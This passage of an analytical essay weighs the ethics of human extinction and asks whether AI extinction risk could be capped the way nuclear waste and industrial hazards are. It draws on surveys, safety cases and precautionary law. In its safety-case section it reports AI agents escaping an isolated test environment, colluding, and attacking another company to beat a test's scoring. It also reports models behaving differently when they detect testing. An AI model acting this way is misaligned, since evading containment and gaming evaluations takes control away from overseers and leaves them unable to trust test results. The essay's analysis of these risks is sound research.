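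Kumar thinks risk is general in the same way. A man's risk of going bald by 50 depends on how often this happens to men like him. A community that buries waste carelessly puts the people who will live near the site at risk, whoever they turn out to be. If it does this for a small gain, when the safe policy would burden nobody comparably, it wrongs them. They can't wholly regret the decision, since they would not exist without it, but they can blame the people who made it for showing too little concern for their lives.

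On this account, our duty to later people is the same kind of duty we have to one another. Kumar thinks this matters in practice because people tend to prioritize obligations they owe to somebody over impersonal ones. If safety in the year 3000 were only an impersonal good, people could too easily put today's jobs first.

A sceptic can reply that decision-makers who know their policy will make nobody worse off have not shown disregard for anybody. Kumar answers that they owe a justification to anyone in the victims' position, and that the fact that the victims would not otherwise have existed plays no part in it. This answer is more convincing for a regulator than for a parent, because a regulator who sets a dose limit never chooses between particular individuals.

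### What changes when nobody is left

Suppose one policy causes a leak that kills 10,000 people in 2300, while another kills everyone in 2100. Harman, Woodward and Kumar would all say that the people who die in 2300 have a complaint against us. Those who die in 2100 have an obvious complaint too, but the people who would have lived after them never exist, so they never fall ill, feel pain or die young.

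The equal protection principle has the same difficulty. A repository that killed everyone in 2100 would exceed its dose limit that year but meet it in every later year, because nobody would be left to receive a dose. The predicted harm to people after 2100 would be zero, which would satisfy the principle's requirement that it be no greater than the harm we permit today.

Woodward's account therefore does not cover the lives that extinction prevents, because a right not to be poisoned does not include a right to be born. Kumar's account has the same limit. Suppose we take a 1% risk of extinction and survive. People in 2300 could say that we gambled with them, but the risk to them was never being born. If that would not have been bad for them, they have no reason of their own to object. They could complain that the same gamble might have left them alive in a ruined world, but apparently not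 that it might have caused extinction.

Part of Harman's account survives. She holds that the good things in people's lives give us some reason to create them, but that reasons against harming are much stronger, so a couple who stay childless do nothing wrong. With waste, the benefits of existence cancel out because there will be people under either policy, but they don't cancel if the alternative is that nobody exists. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, she says that the hard cases are those where someone is choosing whether to have a child at all, and extinction would put humanity as a whole in that position. In her earlier paper she imagined that people several generations from now would inevitably suffer radiation sickness unless we let humanity die out first. She thought it would still be permissible to have children, because the end of humanity would be serious enough to justify this even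 if we counted only the loss to ourselves and to the last generation.

Parfit's 1983 principle doesn't apply to extinction, because it covers only choices in which the same number of people will live. He expected to need a wider principle but had not found one. Extinction is a vast loss if we add up the happiness of everyone who ever lives, but if we take the average, it could be an improvement if later people would have been less happy than those before them. Parfit rejected the average for other reasons.

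Parfit returned to the question in his last paper, *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017). Beard and Kaczmarek explain his view in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019). Never existing isn't worse for anyone, they write, but a good life still benefits the person who lives it. One outcome is therefore in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. This principle covers extinction, because a world without people benefits nobody.

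### Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

Finneron-Burns (2015) takes a much narrower view in *What We Owe to Future People*. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent billions of happy lives, it would end civilisation and intelligent life, people alive at the time might die or suffer, and they might lose hope and purpose. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two, because people who never exist can't reject a principle and she doubts that the end of civilisation matters if nobody is there to miss it.

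This is close to a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to build advanced AI also counts only people alive now.) On this view, whether extinction is wrong depends on how it comes about. Killing everyone or sterilising them by force would be wrong. But Finneron-Burns believes nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction that involved no objectionable means or scenarios.

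Such cases may be rare. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what gives our lives meaning depends on believing that other people will live after us. For example, there may be little point in starting a century-long search for a cancer cure if there will be no patients left to treat. This loss of meaning could be severe even if nobody died early, but only people who knew that extinction was coming would suffer it. A sudden extinction would still thwart people's projects, but they would have no time to despair.

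Even counting only people alive at the time, the objection to risking extinction is very strong, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. But counting only those people implies that it makes little difference whether a small fraction of them survive. In 1984, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people, the two wars kill 7.92 billion and 8 billion, so extinction is about 1% worse if only the deaths matter. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the lesser war, because the survivors of the lesser war could rebuild and humanity could have a long future.

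That judgement usually rests on an impersonal view, which counts the loss of future good lives as bad even if no particular person is worse off. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 1.3 trillion people would be born over the 10,000 years that the EPA's first waste standard covered, about 160 times the number alive now.

The main objection to counting missing lives as heavily as deaths is that childless couples would then be doing something terrible. The philosopher Johann Frick prefers the view that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. He cites John Broome's example of officials judging whether a safer road is worth its cost, who count the people it saves but ignore all the descendants those people will have. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we may ignore the descendants because we know so little about their lives, and that we do count later people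 when a measure such as genetic screening is meant to help them.

Finneron-Burns objects that if possible people had a claim to exist, almost everything we did would be wrong, because almost every act prevents somebody's birth. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such claims can be real but weaker than those of people who exist. Even if these claims were much weaker, the conclusion about extinction might not change. If each of the 1.3 trillion lives counted for only a hundredth as much as a life today, together they would still outweigh the 8 billion people now alive. But that total also depends on humanity otherwise lasting 10,000 years and on those lives being good, and neither is guaranteed.

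Beard and Kaczmarek also suspect that Finneron-Burns would agree that we wrong someone by creating her to live in misery. If so, her interests count even though she would not otherwise have existed, and they see no reason to ignore the interests of people who would have good lives. The two cases are not quite parallel, because only the miserable person would exist to complain. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that none of their arguments would force a determined contractualist to change her mind.

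### A duty to humanity itself

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, objected to risking human extinction on grounds that don't depend on identifying a victim or adding up happiness. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that the effects of our actions must be compatible with genuine human life continuing on earth. In his view, we owe this to the idea of humanity rather than to future individuals, who have no right to be born, because there ought always to be creatures who can take responsibility for what they do. A person may therefore risk her own life but not the existence of humanity. Jonas allowed leaders to gamble with everything only to avert a supreme evil, never for progress.

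The duty applies whoever the later people would be, and it would forbid even a painless extinction. But Jonas based it on the claim that nature contains purposes and that existence is therefore better than nothingness, which many philosophers reject. He also gave no probability below which a danger to humanity is acceptable, so his rule faces Nozick's difficulty about tiny risks.

Frick reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. He argues that humanity has "final value", meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, much as we might want to save a language without wanting as many speakers as possible. This explains why extinction would be bad without implying that couples ought to have more children. It doesn't show how much people alive now should give up to prevent extinction.

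Beard and Kaczmarek have also appealed to obligations to the past. Earlier generations made sacrifices so that others could carry on what they had begun, and we might wrong those earlier generations by ending it. Those people existed, so there is no puzzle about who they are, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead.

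## Could extinction risk from AI be held to a numerical limit?

Jonas set no acceptable probability for the end of humanity, but nuclear regulators set one for the death of an individual living near a waste repository. If their method can be applied to AI, a regulator could estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, compare it with the risk of death that the waste rules allow, and decide whether developers may go ahead.

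### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited almost 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

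The answers varied widely. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to figures quoted in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0 to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because they were probably trained on what people have written, including earlier surveys.

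These figures are not death rates, because the question sets no date and includes futures in which everyone survives but machines hold power permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation, which scattered groups of people might survive, and notes that a probability means little without a time span and stated assumptions.

Small differences in wording also change the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who led the report on the 2023 survey, gave different respondents different versions of the question. The median rose from 5% to 10% when the question mentioned humans' inability to control advanced AI, although losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every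 occupation at 2098. When answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years, the respondents are unlikely to have a precise probability of extinction in mind.

Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average answer was 50.5% before the discussion began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Named individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us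 all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

A question better suited to a safety limit is how likely AI is to reduce the world's population to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked it in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median answer was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a few years. Both groups answered before the rapid advances in AI of the following four years.

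### The estimates against the radiation limits

By the EPA's figures, a year of exposure at 15 mrem carries an 8.6 in a million chance of fatal cancer, and a year at 100 mrem carries a 57.5 in a million chance. How AI compares depends on when the danger comes. It might come all at once, if the outcome depends on whether the first system capable of overpowering people does so. A 10% chance of extinction within one year is about 1,700 times the yearly risk at 100 mrem. If the same 10% is spread evenly over a century, the yearly risk is about 0.105% (0.99895^100 ≈ 0.9), which is about 18 times the risk at 100 mrem.

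| Chance of catastrophe | All in one year, compared with 100 mrem | All in one year, compared with 15 mrem | Yearly risk over a century | Compared with 100 mrem | Compared with 15 mrem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 times | 1,200 times | 0.010% | 1.7 times | 12 times |
| 10% | 1,700 times | 12,000 times | 0.105% | 18 times | 122 times |
| 25% | 4,300 times | 29,000 times | 0.287% | 50 times | 334 times |

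The table assumes that every catastrophe would cause extinction. If extinction accounts for only a tenth of the median 10% estimate, its chance is 1%, so the first row applies and the risk is still above both limits. To meet the 100 mrem limit over a century, the chance of extinction would have to be below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

Some informed people think the extinction risk from AI is within such limits. LeCun's estimate would meet even the 15 mrem limit if the risk were spread over a century. The superforecasters' 0.38% works out at 49 chances in a million a year up to 2100, just inside the 100 mrem limit, while the specialists' 3% is nearly seven times over it. Expert estimates therefore fall on both sides of each limit, and a regulator who adopted one would still have to decide whom to believe.

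### When everyone dies together

The limit was also designed for a different kind of harm. Suppose each of 8 billion people independently faced the yearly risk of death associated with 100 mrem, which is one in 17,400. About 460,000 would die of it every year, but with some 130 million births a year, humanity would survive. Now suppose there were instead a one in 17,400 chance each year that everybody died. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same, but nobody would die in most years, and humanity would end if the event happened.

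The difference grows with time. If a hazard that would kill everybody at once had a yearly chance of 1 in 17,400, humanity would have a 56% chance of surviving 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 10^25 chance of surviving the million years that the Yucca Mountain rule covers. A limit written to protect people for a million years would therefore permit near-certain extinction. Even at the yearly risk from 15 mrem, humanity would have only about 1 chance in 5,400 of lasting that long.

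A limit on individual risk restricts only one person's chance of dying, so it doesn't account for the possibility that everyone dies. It is adequate for a leaking waste repository, where the deaths are spread over centuries and survivors can repair the site or move away.

### Limits that fall as the death toll rises

Safety regulators in other industries already treat large accidents differently. Societal risk criteria set the highest tolerable frequency of an accident according to how many people it would kill. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive said that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. Analysts commonly extend this to other death tolls by lowering the frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. If N is the number of deaths,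 the highest tolerable yearly frequency is

F = 0.01 ÷ N

Dutch authorities for decades used a stricter guideline for hazardous sites, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer:

F = 0.001 ÷ N²

| Deaths in one accident | British formula, yearly chance | Dutch formula, yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
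| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

An engineer can work with either formula for a fire at a chemical plant, although the two lead to different decisions. The formulas differ by a factor of ten times the number of deaths, which is 80 billion for 8 billion deaths, so the answer depends more on the exponent as the number of deaths grows. The British formula gives each death the same weight whatever the size of the accident, while the Dutch formula adds an aversion to large accidents. No accident record shows how strong that aversion should be for an accident that would kill everyone.

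Neither regulator meant its formula to cover extinction. The British formula was based on a case with 50 deaths, and 8 billion is 160 million times as many. Extended that far, it would limit the chance of extinction to less than 2% over a period as long as the age of the universe, and nobody could show that any activity was that safe. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in 100 million years, so that natural risk alone is several thousand times the British limit.

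The formulas also count only people who would die. If we add the 1.3 trillion who might be born over the next 10,000 years, the British limit becomes about 160 times stricter and the Dutch one about 27,000 times stricter. Someone who holds a person-affecting view would refuse to add them, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count them before working out the limit.

Still, the superforecasters' estimate, which just met the 100 mrem limit, is about 39 million times too high for the more lenient of the two formulas. Anyone who accepts that a single accident should be rarer the more people it kills, even if only in proportion, can't defend the currently estimated risk by pointing to what the radiation rules allow.

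### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could cause nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea to fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, the reaction might spread around the world and end humanity. Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the meeting, travelled across the country to consult Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the project's work in Chicago. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the reaction would die out.

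The calculation compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast electrons in very hot air radiate energy away. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, the fire can't spread. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses and still found that the losses were larger, though by less than a factor of two at the worst temperature. They considered a spreading reaction unlikely, but recommended further work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundation".

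The limit of three in a million often attributed to Compton comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than that, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower. No calculation with that result is known to survive. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes a demand for a firm conclusion that the bomb couldn't ignite the air or the sea, but gives no number. Bethe later insisted that the physics had ruled out the disaster and that there had never been a probability to discuss.

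If the figure were genuine, whether the risk was acceptable would depend on the kind of limit applied. A one-off chance of three in a million is about a third of a person's risk from one year of exposure at 15 mrem, so the waste rules would allow it. But the world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the expected number of deaths would have been 6,900. The extended British formula would have required a chance about 700,000 times smaller.

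The episode is better evidence that scientists can take such a danger seriously than that they can reliably determine whether it is real. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that bomb designers got another thermonuclear calculation badly wrong. They assumed that one form of lithium in the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It did contribute, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, spreading fallout over inhabited islands. The argument about nitrogen, unlike the assumption about lithium, had a physical margin for error.

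### Particle colliders and the chance of a mistake

Physicists returned to the question in 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The physicists who reviewed the risk pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider could produce, and those bodies still exist.

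The evidence needed careful interpretation, because a particle made by a cosmic ray would usually pass through a planet, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore assessed the risk from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. Such stars survive far longer than they could if cosmic rays created dangerous black holes inside them.

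One team had calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster at Brookhaven was below 2 in 100 million, and considered this reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied that bound by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths, which no laboratory would be allowed to cause. He then compared the risk with radiation policy, as above, but used total deaths instead of the risk to one person. He found that consistency with that policy required a yearly chance of extinction of at most about 1 in 10 billion, even without giving extra weight to large disasters or any weight to later generations. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone over a century, its average yearly risk is about 10 million times his limit.

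Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a review puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, the review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if it does. The total is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001

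or 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure. Almost all of the remaining danger lies in the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help, but a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions would.

The collider reviewers had several such arguments, which is a good reason to accept their conclusion. The objection is far more damaging to the extended British and Dutch formulas. If an argument has even a 1 in a million chance of containing an undetected mistake, it can't credibly establish a risk as low as 1 in 800 billion, unless disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the argument failed.

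### What would count as proof of safety for AI?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. A nuclear waste repository's safety case rests on well-understood physics and natural analogues such as Oklo, and reviewers of collider safety could point to cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. AI developers have no comparable evidence, because there is no natural example of a machine more capable than people for them to study.

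In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that developers could make instead. A developer can argue that a system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or, for very advanced systems, that other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test but weakens as systems become more capable. The others depend on how a system behaves when it has a chance to do damage, which is hard to test safely.

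An incident in July 2026 weakened the second kind of argument. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattacks escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to two outside investigations reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and how to beat it. Nobody died, but this was the sort of failure that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had in mind, because any safety argument that assumed the isolation would hold would have been wrong, however careful the rest of its calculations were.

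Developers publish thresholds for what a system can do, not for how likely it is to kill people. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable and then derive capability thresholds from that. They didn't think risk estimates were reliable enough yet to base decisions on directly.

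When developers do assess the risk itself, they tend to describe it in words rather than numbers. In 2025 Anthropic examined whether one of its models might sabotage work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". An applicant for a nuclear waste repository would have to give a numerical estimate of the radiation dose.

Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI limits how likely a catastrophe may be. The California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The British criterion uses almost the same number but also sets a maximum frequency. The EU code, which is voluntary and was published in 2025, asks companies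 to define their own tiers of risk and to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that had published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025. It also warned that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Repository assessors have never had this problem, because water moves through rock the same way whether or not geologists are observing it.

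In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case that a developer prepares only before selling a product would come too late to prevent harm like the attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during a company's own testing programme.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Nuclear licensing works this way. Hatz found that researchers studying domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear regulation, although they also acknowledged that AI systems are opaque, that private companies control them and that the goals of safety regulation may be ambiguous.

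Regulation of nuclear waste repositories relied on three things that AI still lacks. No government or major developer appears to have adopted a maximum probability of extinction, so a safety case has no limit to meet. There is no accepted way to convert capability test results into a probability of death, as there is for converting a radiation dose into a risk of cancer. And no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews safety cases with the power to refuse a licence. Developers would also have to share a single limit, as radiation sites often do, because if ten of them each ran a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, the total would be about 1 in 100.

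### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Sceptics object that these calculations start from numbers without a sound basis, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. For extinction by AI, they argue, there are neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so estimates rest only on personal judgement. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much, because nobody can build a record of predicting events that happen at most once.

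Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the predictions aren't falsifiable. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps that making a deadly virus requires the right sequence, temperature, order and surroundings, and that an attempt would probably fail. Xing's objection is more useful for a safety case because it concerns a specific step that researchers can study.

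In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI by multiplying his probabilities for six claims about the period up to 2070: that people could build powerful AI agents (65%), that they would have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe agents would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seemed attractive to use (40%), that some agents would seek power in damaging ways (65%), that this would disempower humanity (40%), and that the disempowerment would be a catastrophe (95%). The result was about 5%, and halving any one of the six probabilities would halve it. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

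Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the argument for the fourth claim. Power is useful for almost any goal, but so is money, and most people who want money don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument has to show that many AI systems would want power enough to accept humanity's ruin to get it. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments, including a set of mathematical theorems, don't show this. Changing only Carlsmith's fourth figure, from 65% to 1%, would lower his total from 5% to 0.08%. Spread over the years to 2070, that would meet the 100 mrem limit.

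Thorstad supports his view partly with conversations in which a language model refused to consider giving everybody tumours to cure cancer faster. What a model says in conversation is weak evidence of how it will act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also built on language models, and being able to explain why something is wrong evidently didn't stop them. But breaking into a company to beat a test is very different from aiming to rule the world.

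The probability could be high even if nobody can estimate it well. Weitzman made this point about extreme warming, and it applies more strongly to AI because there is even less evidence. An official who finds 0.01% and 10% equally believable should act on the average of about 5%, which is about 500 times the lower figure. Hanania concludes from the surveys that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers answered that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, since either would have to fall by several orders of magnitude. Both figures exceed the radiation limits, and they exceed the societal limits by even more.

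Sceptics can fairly reply that averaging gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number, and that anyone could stop a project by inventing a catastrophe for it. Ignorance should count against a developer only when there is some evidence of how the harm could happen. For radiation, the EPA could point to known cancers at higher doses. For AI, there is now evidence that agents can escape a test environment and cooperate on something nobody asked for, but hardly any that they could kill everyone.

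Licensing rules decide in advance who must resolve uncertainty about a risk. The Department of Energy couldn't have won a licence for Yucca Mountain from the NRC by arguing that the dose in 300,000 years was unknowable and that nobody had proved it dangerous, but AI developers can proceed on roughly that basis today.

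## Do precaution and keeping options open carry over to AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law requires every state to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. If they are right, one of the principles behind the chemical treaties already applies to AI, and a government that lets AI developers go ahead until somebody proves the danger may be breaking international law.

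### Does the law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary approach, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration and the Stockholm Convention. They claim that it has become a general principle of international law and also covers dangers outside the environment. They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all, but think precaution is meant for such disputes. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who said of climate change in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," speaking for small island states that couldn't wait for conclusive evidence.

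The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says the right to life requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to natural disasters, so the threat doesn't have to come from a person. Private companies have no direct obligations under human rights law, but a state must regulate those on its territory and can be responsible for the harm they cause abroad.

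Several steps in this argument are weak, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge some of them. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel said that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach doesn't by itself shift the burden of proof to whoever proposes a risky activity. Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to bear that burden because developers hold most of the information, but concede that this reading lacks enough international support.

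One of their examples, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders to the Human Rights Committee, also supports the other side. The islanders said Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas, which they expected to make their islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The committee was willing to consider a threat that far ahead but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The government of an AI company's home country could likewise argue that it still has time to act.

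Even if the duty exists, it requires only due diligence. A government could probably satisfy it by requiring safety tests and incident reports, without stopping anyone from training a more powerful system. It would also be hard to enforce where it matters most. The United States has ratified the treaty but doesn't let individuals complain to the committee, and China has never ratified it.

The precautionary principle probably permits governments to regulate AI strictly today, but it is doubtful that it requires them to. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a state protecting health may in good faith rely on a respected minority of scientists. A government that limited dangerous AI systems could use similar reasoning against a foreign company or trading partner that demanded proof of danger first.

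### Is delay dangerous too?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), which Druzin and colleagues quote, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". In South Africa, for example, both spraying DDT and not spraying it could harm children.

Critics of AI regulation make the same point about delay. John McGinnis, another American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain and extraordinary while experts still disagree about whether it threatens our existence, so regulators should wait until they know more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sees a different danger, that stopping might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A rule against every possible serious harm would therefore forbid both building AI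 and not building it.

Sunstein himself accepted a narrower rule, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When people face a possible catastrophe and can't assign it a probability, regulators may insist on a large margin of safety with less evidence than usual, as long as they choose the cheapest measures that work. This answers McGinnis fairly well. If safety rules delay a cancer treatment by five years, many people will die because of the delay, but humanity will still get the treatment, whereas it can't recover from extinction. Waiting to learn more is also a poor plan if people might learn what they need to know only when the catastrophe happens.

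The narrower rule doesn't answer Amodei, because in his argument delay could lead to the same catastrophe. Suppose that whichever company first builds a very powerful system determines what happens to everyone. A careful company's system has a 2% chance of causing extinction if the company builds it now, or 1% after another year of safety work. A careless rival's system has a 10% chance. If p is the probability that the rival overtakes the careful company during that year, the total risk from waiting is

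0.10p + 0.01(1 − p)

Waiting reduces the risk from 2% only if p, the chance that the rival gets ahead, is less than about 11%. If p is 30%, waiting raises the risk to 3.7%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company deciding whether to pause alone needs the probabilities that precaution was supposed to let it do without. If the rival pauses too, p falls to zero and waiting halves the risk to 1%. So precaution is a much better argument for a joint pause than for a unilateral one.

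### Can we keep our options open?

Supporters of retrievable nuclear waste want later people to be able to change a decision that turns out badly. Their reason applies more strongly to extinction risk from AI, because extinction would leave nobody to reverse it or make any later decision, whereas even a sealed waste repository can be dug up at great expense.

The same reason applies if people survive but permanently lose control. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has rejected the idea that humans should do this and disputed the reporting. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, warned in November 2026 that even a system perfectly in line with human values could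 slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A handover might go well for the people who chose it, but their grandchildren would still have lost the power to choose anything else.

Keeping the choice open is much harder with AI than with nuclear waste, though. A country can leave spent fuel in guarded steel and concrete casks for another fifty years at a fairly predictable cost, and the fuel becomes less radioactive over that time. An AI developer that pauses has to keep resisting pressure to restart while its competitors catch up. Chips and training methods may also improve during a long pause, so the first system trained afterward could be a bigger jump than any before it.

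Some steps in AI development can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it for another purpose. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, provided nobody has stolen them. Once it publishes them, it can't withdraw the thousands of copies that other people have downloaded. Unlike DDT in soil, which eventually breaks down, the weights can be copied perfectly for ever.

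Most published models can't do anything catastrophic, and an old model becomes less threatening as defenders get better ones. But Druzin and colleagues point out that it takes far less to run dangerous software than to build a nuclear weapon, and governments can monitor weapons factories more easily than software. A developer that can't tell what a new model might enable people to do has a strong reason not to publish its weights yet.

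The principle is therefore most useful for judging particular steps. Training a model that its developer can still delete closes fewer options than publishing it or letting it run a country's power grid. France applies similar reasoning to its planned waste repository, where Parliament must vote again before full operation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei has proposed a comparable check for AI. A regulator would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He didn't say where the thresholds should be.

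Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that U.S. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban building superintelligent AI. A later Congress could repeal the ban, so it would leave later generations more choice than an uncontrollable superintelligent AI would.

### Who would carry the burden?

The nuclear waste treaty requires governments to avoid leaving undue burdens to later generations, and it presupposes that those generations will exist. The requirement gives no grounds for objecting to extinction, because nobody would be left to guard anything or pay for it. On this measure alone, a leaking repository that needs repair would be worse than the end of humanity.

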